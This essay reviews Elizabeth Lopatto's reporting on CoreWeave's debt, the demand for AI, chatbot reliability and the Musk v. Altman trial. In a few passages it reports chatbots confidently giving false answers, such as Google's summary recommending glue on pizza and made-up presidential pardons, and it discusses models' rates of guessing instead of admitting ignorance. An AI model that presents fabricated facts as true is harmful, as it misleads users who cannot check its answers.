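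Lopatto explained the falling interest rates on these loans with two imaginary lenders. Problem Child Holdings charges a neocloud 15 percent because it isn't sure what the chips are worth, then sells the loan to other investors. Night Prowler Credit sees the profits and offers the next borrower 13 percent, so Problem Child cuts its rate to 12.5 percent. Neither lender has learned more about the risk, and a firm that plans to sell the loan has little reason to investigate it. Most of the early lenders were private credit firms, which are investment firms that make loans but aren't banks, and they had a lot of cash to lend.

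This probably explains some of the fall in CoreWeave's rates, but rates also fall when a loan gets safer. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that CoreWeave was discussing a new loan, tied to customer contracts, at 7 to 7.5 percent. Its junk bonds, which rating agencies consider risky, have no contracts behind them and pay about twice as much, so lenders are still charging CoreWeave more for riskier debt.

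Finally, Lopatto argues that losses could reach the banks. Private credit firms had themselves borrowed about $300 billion from banks as of June 2025, according to a Moody's report that she cited. About half of the companies that borrow from private lenders also have bank loans, which they draw on heavily when they are in trouble. CoreWeave, for example, had a $2.5 billion credit line with JPMorgan Chase. If several neoclouds failed at once, the losses would fall first on private lenders and the pension funds and universities that invest with them, and then on the banks.

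Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former deputy Treasury secretary, told Lopatto that the situation was "rhyming" with the 2008 financial crisis. Lopatto acknowledged that she was speculating, and she included evidence against a crash on that scale. GPU-backed loans were a small part of the technology industry's debt, and the strategist Peter Berezin did not think AI debt could directly cause a financial crisis.

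### CoreWeave a year later

CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 are directly comparable with those for the quarter Lopatto studied. The recent figures come from Dina, and the earlier ones from Lopatto and the company's release on Business Wire.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $1.4 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $51.9 million | $207 million |
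| Interest | $310 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Debt | $14 billion, by Lopatto's count | $46.9 billion |

Luria was right that CoreWeave would have to keep borrowing. Its debt more than tripled, and the gap between operating income and interest grew from about $258 million to $639 million. The company has also said it won't sell more unsecured debt at current rates through 2027, so one way of borrowing has become too expensive for now.

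But operating income quadrupled, and interest is now about four times operating income instead of six. Revenue also grew faster than interest between the second and third quarters of 2026, by about 42 percent against 32. If that continued for long enough, CoreWeave could outgrow its debt, though Lopatto had said she couldn't see how it would. Some of the current loss is a matter of timing, because the company pays interest on buildings before anyone rents them. Customers had contracted for $132.5 billion of future service by the end of September, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from them over the following three months. Those payments would reduce its need to borrow, and Lopatto's article hadn't considered them.

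CoreWeave's share price has been a poor guide to whether Lopatto was right. The company went public at $40 a share and was trading at about $75 when her article came out. The price was about $92 on October 6, 2026, according to figures in Thoelcke's *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (2026), but a month later it had fallen by half, to $45.89. Thoelcke blamed the company's heavy debt and fears that newly elected governors would block data centers. Lopatto had predicted trouble with the debt, but no one could have expected her to predict the fears about governors.

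The shares rose after the November results, then briefly fell below $40 on November 20, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper. They recovered to $56.93, but by the first weekend of December they had fallen 16 percent from that price, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). That puts them at about $48, which is lower than when Lopatto's article appeared, though they traded higher than that for part of the year.

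Other critics were more reckless. Where's Your Ed At's *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, published around the time of the public offering, said it was unclear how the company would last six months. Lopatto set no date herself, but she quoted Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, who said CoreWeave was likely to fall "in the very near future". The company is still in business more than a year later.

Her theory about Nvidia got some early support in January 2026, when, according to vesperosint, Nvidia put another $2 billion into CoreWeave at $87.20 a share. The investment fits her view that Nvidia wants the neoclouds to survive, though it wasn't quite a rescue, since CoreWeave wasn't failing at the time. At December's price, Nvidia has lost almost half of that investment on paper. Her argument about rivals will take longer to test, because the OpenAI contract she described runs for five years from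 2025 and Meta's lasts until 2031.

### The demand for AI

Lopatto's doubts about demand are easier to judge. In the CoreWeave article she wrote that it was still unclear whether people would pay for ChatGPT, and that she was skeptical of AI as a consumer technology, partly because she found chatbots unreliable. She thought it probably had real uses in business. But she also cited an MIT Media Lab finding that 95 percent of businesses were getting no return on their AI investments, without saying how the researchers had measured returns. She had been more careful in 2017, when she explained why a 99 percent figure for brain damage in football players was misleading.

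So far, demand has grown faster than her doubts suggested it would. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168 percent higher than a year earlier, Dina reported, and its backlog of signed contracts grew by more than 25 percent between June and September.

Its largest customers in 2025 were companies like Microsoft and OpenAI, which use the chips to build and sell their own AI. Their orders depend on what they expect to sell, so Lopatto could still be partly right about consumers. But the slowdown she warned about, in which data center supply catches up with demand, has not happened yet.

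Chip rental prices also indicate that old chips have so far kept their value better than Burry's warning suggested. In August 2026, Intrator said that the newest chips were renting at record prices and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune (2026) reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also described a seller's market for shorter rentals in *How to price a GPU loan*, with some neoclouds asking customers to pay for the whole contract up front.

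This makes CoreWeave's losses look worse. Lopatto had written that the company had no obvious path to profit unless businesses and consumers adopted AI very quickly, which was the best case. The past year has been close to that best case for sellers of computing power, and CoreWeave still lost $709 million in a quarter. Its defenders can reply that it is losing money because it is building so fast, and that the rental income will come later. Lopatto answered that argument with the example of Pets.com, which failed in 2000 even though selling pet food online turned out to be a good idea. In 2017, PetSmart paid $3.35 billion for Chewy, which had much the same business.

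Investors are nervous again, and not only about neoclouds. On November 24, 2026, Anthropic's newly listed shares fell 9 percent, dropping below their offering price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). CoreWeave fell 8 percent the same day. Lopatto could fairly repeat what she said about Alphabet in 2024, that good results aren't enough for investors who expect perfect ones. But Alphabet's bad day in 2024 didn't mean demand for AI was about to run out, and Anthropic's doesn't either.

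## What has she said about AI's abilities and risks, and about OpenAI's founders?

Lopatto has distrusted chatbots since at least 2024, which is one reason for her doubts about demand. That year, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Weeks later, Lopatto found that they still recommended glue. She has since made broader claims about what AI is and who wants it. In the spring of 2026, she also covered the trial in which Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, accused each other of trying to control the company.

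### Pardons that never happened

In December 2024, President Biden pardoned his son Hunter, and people started looking for earlier presidents who had pardoned relatives. Some of them asked chatbots and passed on false answers. The worst public mistake was an Esquire column by Charles P. Pierce, which depended entirely on a pardon that George H.W. Bush had supposedly given his son Neil. Bush had given no such pardon, and Esquire retracted the column.

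Lopatto responded with "Stop Using Generative AI as a Search Engine", in which she took readers through her own fact-checking. She also emailed Hearst, which owns Esquire, to ask whether Pierce had used ChatGPT. A spokesperson said he hadn't, but wouldn't explain the error, so Lopatto never established that a chatbot caused it. The blogger John Gruber, who replied to her in *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Generative AI Bullshit Bathwater* on Daring Fireball, thought one was probably involved somewhere.

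She agreed that a reporter should check whatever ChatGPT produces, but her main concern was people who aren't journalists. She suspected that the public errors were a small sample, and that far more often "a normal person is using ChatGPT and trusting the information it gives them", with nobody to issue a correction. That is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody notices the mistakes she had in mind. She also argued that chatbots made more work for her, because the old Google gave her a link to a primary source, while a chatbot gave her an answer and she still had to find the source.

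Gruber called the article excellent but disagreed with its headline. He uses a search engine when he wants a particular page and ChatGPT when he wants an answer, and he treats ChatGPT like a college intern whose work he has to double-check. As an example, he asked the 4o version for a list of controversial presidential pardons of relatives, friends and officials. He was "quite certain" that everything on the list was true. It left out Donald Trump's pardon of his former adviser Steve Bannon, but when Gruber asked for more of Trump's pardons, he got 13, including Bannon's. He thought Lopatto's objections sounded like the warnings in the 1990s against citing web pages. Those warnings were correct that anyone could write a page and change it at any time, but people learned to use the web anyway.

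Gruber's test was a single question about a well-documented subject, and he already knew enough to notice that Bannon was missing. Lopatto was worried about people who wouldn't notice, and his advice doesn't help them much, though it is better for anyone who will check.

At least one leading model has since become less prone to guessing. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 percent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. It also answered slightly more questions correctly.

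The guessing rates leave out the questions a model gets right, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, makes something up for five and admits ignorance on the other five. Its rate is 50 percent, although only five of its 100 responses were false. People who ask easy questions will therefore get made-up answers less often than the rates suggest, but they will have trouble telling which answers are guesses, as Lopatto complained in 2024.

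In *Silicon Valley has forgotten what normal people want*, an April 2026 essay that the site Digitpatrox reposted, she more or less acknowledged that most people had ignored her advice to stop. She wrote that chatbots were replacing Google Search, partly because Google had let its results get worse. By then she also objected that people who get their answers from a chatbot don't visit the websites the information came from, so those websites may not survive. This argument is stronger than the one about accuracy because it would still apply if the models stopped making mistakes.

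### "An imaginary thing"

The same essay contains her fullest account of what AI is good for. She described large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as "at best, an enterprise technology" that might help organize data or speed up coding. She thought most students used them to cheat and most adults used them to look things up. She doesn't want to write code, so a tool that makes coding easier is of no use to her. A robot servant would have to be as good a deal as her dishwasher. She thought apps that generate music were mostly useful to people trying to make money from Spotify playlists, because people who want to make music generally learn an instrument.

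Newser's *The People Giving Us AI Don't Know What We Actually Want* (2026) called the essay "sharply observed", and the essay is good on the vanity of founders who think they are discovering things that others have known for a century. It is weaker on AI. Lopatto grouped language models with NFTs and the metaverse, two products that Silicon Valley promoted and few people wanted, but she made a big concession in admitting that AI was more useful and that consumers had adopted it widely, at least while it was free. In her point about coding, she also overlooks that people who never write software still use it, and that some work for companies that could use AI to do part of their jobs.

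She dismissed that last possibility too quickly. She wrote that the people who predict that AI will dominate the future and take jobs "are the people who are hoping that will be true." Some of them certainly are. But later that month, in *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared* (2026), she described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as "an imaginary thing that many AI researchers are nonetheless afraid of", which suggests that some people who expect AGI don't want it.

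Lopatto's remark about AGI was a parenthetical aside in her report on Musk's first day of testimony. Musk had told the jury that AGI meant a computer "as smart as any human, arguably smarter than any human." Lopatto wrote that language models "are not the same as intelligence" and that people had been lowering the bar for AGI for some time. She didn't pursue the subject because the case wasn't about it.

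Lopatto called AGI "imaginary" in a parenthesis, a passing remark rather than a full theory. She could have meant that nobody had built AGI yet, which tells us little about whether researchers are right to fear it. She could also have meant that nobody ever will, but she gave no argument for that. Her point about definitions was stronger. Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* noted that even experts struggle to define AGI, although OpenAI's mission is to ensure that it benefits humanity. With such a loose definition, a company could declare success without building anything like the machine Musk described.

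Whether a language model is intelligent is also a separate question from what it can do. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 69 percent on Artificial Analysis's version of a test of business workflows, up from 60 percent for its predecessor. On a test of long office projects, it gained about 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A model with that lead would normally win about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Lopatto was right that this is enterprise technology, but "data organization" understates what it can do, and her "at best" looks wrong.

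### Extinction and regulation

Lopatto took no position in her trial coverage on whether AI could wipe out humanity or on how governments should regulate it. Musk's lawyers wanted to question expert witnesses about the subject, and one of them told Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, "We all could die as the result of artificial intelligence." The judge excluded the subject. Lopatto reported the exchange in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026), which covered the trial live from the courtroom.

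She was more openly disappointed when the judge excluded the safety details of particular products. She had been looking forward to hearing about "MechaHitler", the name that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, once gave itself. She had also hoped to hear about Altman's apology to a Canadian town after OpenAI failed to flag a mass shooter.

Lopatto has written mostly about harms that have already happened: false answers, websites losing readers, and AI-written books crowding out human authors on Amazon. This reflects what she covers, so we can't infer from it what she thinks about longer-term risks.

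### Musk on the stand

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. OpenAI later added a for-profit business, and by the time of the trial it was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, their co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the charitable mission he had paid for. DW reported that he wanted about $150 billion in damages for an OpenAI nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and return OpenAI to nonprofit status. Altman responded that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely.

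Lopatto had seen Musk charm a jury in his 2019 defamation trial, so his flat performance this time surprised her. (She wrote that the jury had found him "not guilty", but that was a civil case.) He spent much of his first day on his biography and his other companies. She thought the question that mattered was whether OpenAI had broken its promise and tricked him into donating, and he kept straying from it. His lawyers also brought up the 2017 talks in which he had considered a for-profit arm himself. She thought it was weak to argue that he had agreed to a for-profit business, just "not THAT for-profit model".

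That is a little unfair to Musk. He testified that he could accept a limited for-profit business that served the nonprofit, but not one that overshadowed it. A small business that supports a charity is different from an $852 billion company with a charity attached. But he had trouble showing that anyone had promised him the first kind.

The cross-examination went much worse for Musk. In *Elon Musk's worst enemy in court is Elon Musk*, Lopatto recalled typing in her notes that she had never felt more sympathetic to Altman. William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, spent hours trying to get Musk to answer yes-or-no questions. Musk had told the jury that morning that he didn't lose his temper. Then Savitt asked about a four-page term sheet for the for-profit business, which Altman had sent Musk in 2018. Musk said he had read only a highlighted warning at the top. When Savitt pointed out that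 Musk hadn't mentioned this in his earlier deposition, Musk raised his voice: "I said I didn't look closely! I read the headline!"

Lopatto came to believe that Musk stopped his quarterly payments because he wasn't going to get full control. The documents support her fairly well. Musk had asked for 51 percent of the shares and four of the first seven board seats. He testified that the board would later grow to 12 and that new investors would dilute his power, but he acknowledged that he would have had control at the start. While still on OpenAI's board, he also hired one of its researchers, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. Lopatto called Karpathy "OpenAI's second-best engineer", which misstates an email in which Musk ranked him second in the world in computer vision.

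Later in the trial, Musk's lawyers attacked Microsoft's right to approve some of OpenAI's transactions. Microsoft had provided more than 90 percent of OpenAI's initial investments but did not control the board. Lopatto pointed out in live posts from the courtroom that Microsoft had put in more money than Musk and had less control than he had wanted.

*OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, a summary of one of Lopatto's articles, describes Brockman as pedantic and evasive on the stand and says his journal was considered the best evidence for Musk up to that point. But a few days later, Lopatto wrote about the notes of Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has children with Musk, in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (2026).

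### Altman's credibility

Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial trying to show that Altman was a liar. Former board members testified that they had removed him as chief executive in 2023 because of a pattern of behavior involving "his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so."

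Lopatto thought Altman did well on the stand. Her report was headlined "Sam Altman was winning on the stand, but it might not be enough", and the subheading suggested that Musk may have done lasting damage to Altman's reputation. She admired Altman's skill at insulting Musk under oath, but she didn't think he or anyone else involved was honest. In *Closing time* (2026), her report on the final arguments, she concluded that "all these fucking liars deserve each other".

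Lopatto was unsympathetic to Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati had supplied some of the chats that got Altman fired, then told him what the board was doing, and never told employees about her part in it. Lopatto wrote that people called Altman a snake but Murati was "no better". This criticism of Murati's conduct is fair, but it doesn't mean her testimony was false. Murati said under oath that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026).

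### Gossip

Lopatto concluded that the trial had mostly exposed embarrassing private details. In *Closing time* she called gossip "the real point of this trial" and listed her favorite items. One was a trophy shaped like the back half of a donkey. OpenAI employees had bought it for Josh Achiam, a safety researcher whom Musk had called a jackass at a 2018 staff meeting.

Her posts in the live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026) show that the story behind the trophy is more serious than her list suggests. Musk was leaving OpenAI and worried that Google's DeepMind would reach AGI first. Achiam thought Musk was proposing to race DeepMind, which seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless", and told him so in front of 50 or 60 people. In his suit, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, so it mattered whether he had insulted an employee for raising a safety concern.

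Other items on the list were also substantive. Musk admitted that xAI had trained its models partly on the output of other companies' models, including OpenAI's, a technique called distillation. Lopatto had suspected something like this in 2024 because xAI had built Grok so quickly. Brockman and other engineers had worked on Tesla's self-driving software while they were supposed to be working for OpenAI. If a nonprofit's staff were doing unpaid work for a donor's car company, that raises a question about the use of charitable money and casts doubt on Musk's claim to have been protecting the charity.

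Her main conclusion was that "Elon Musk sucks at AI." xAI was losing money and researchers, and it had agreed to let Anthropic use one of its huge data centers. Despite these real problems, the company made a competitive model. Four months later, Grok 4.6 came second on the business workflow test with 67 percent, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. A company that was hopeless at AI would not have done that well, though this is only one test and distillation may have helped.

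### A verdict about timing

On May 18, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she agreed with it. The time limit for a lawsuit usually starts when a person learns about the harm, or should have. Musk's failure to read a four-page document in 2018 therefore probably hurt his case more than his temper did.

Lopatto had been skeptical of Musk's case from the first day, when she wrote that the trial was effectively over if the defense could tell a clearer story. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy did that by putting the evidence in chronological order, while Molo called Brockman "Greg Altman" and told the jury that Musk wasn't asking for money. The judge corrected that last claim, because Musk was asking for money, though not for himself. Lopatto was right about the winner, but she had emphasized Musk's behavior and the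 weakness of his claims much more than the deadline.

Because the case was decided on timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Other journalists gave more weight than Lopatto did to that question and the underlying question of trust. In *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Axios described the central issue as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, and judged that neither side had told a reassuring story. Musk's lawyers had brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, such as the chip startup Cerebras. OpenAI's lawyers had asked Musk why xAI was fighting a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The Inquirer thought the trial had exposed the "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires steering AI.

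Fortune (2026) reported that the judge warned the lawyers early on that the trial was not about AI safety, though she said a federal court might hold such a trial someday. Some of the testimony still concerned safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models. Lopatto complained in her post about him that nobody had asked why he is called Zico, and her colleague Hayden Field reported the delays. This was a minor lapse, since they were sharing the work. But a committee like Kolter's can only do its job if executives tell it the truth about their models, so Murati's accusation against Altman matters more than most of what Lopatto put on her list.
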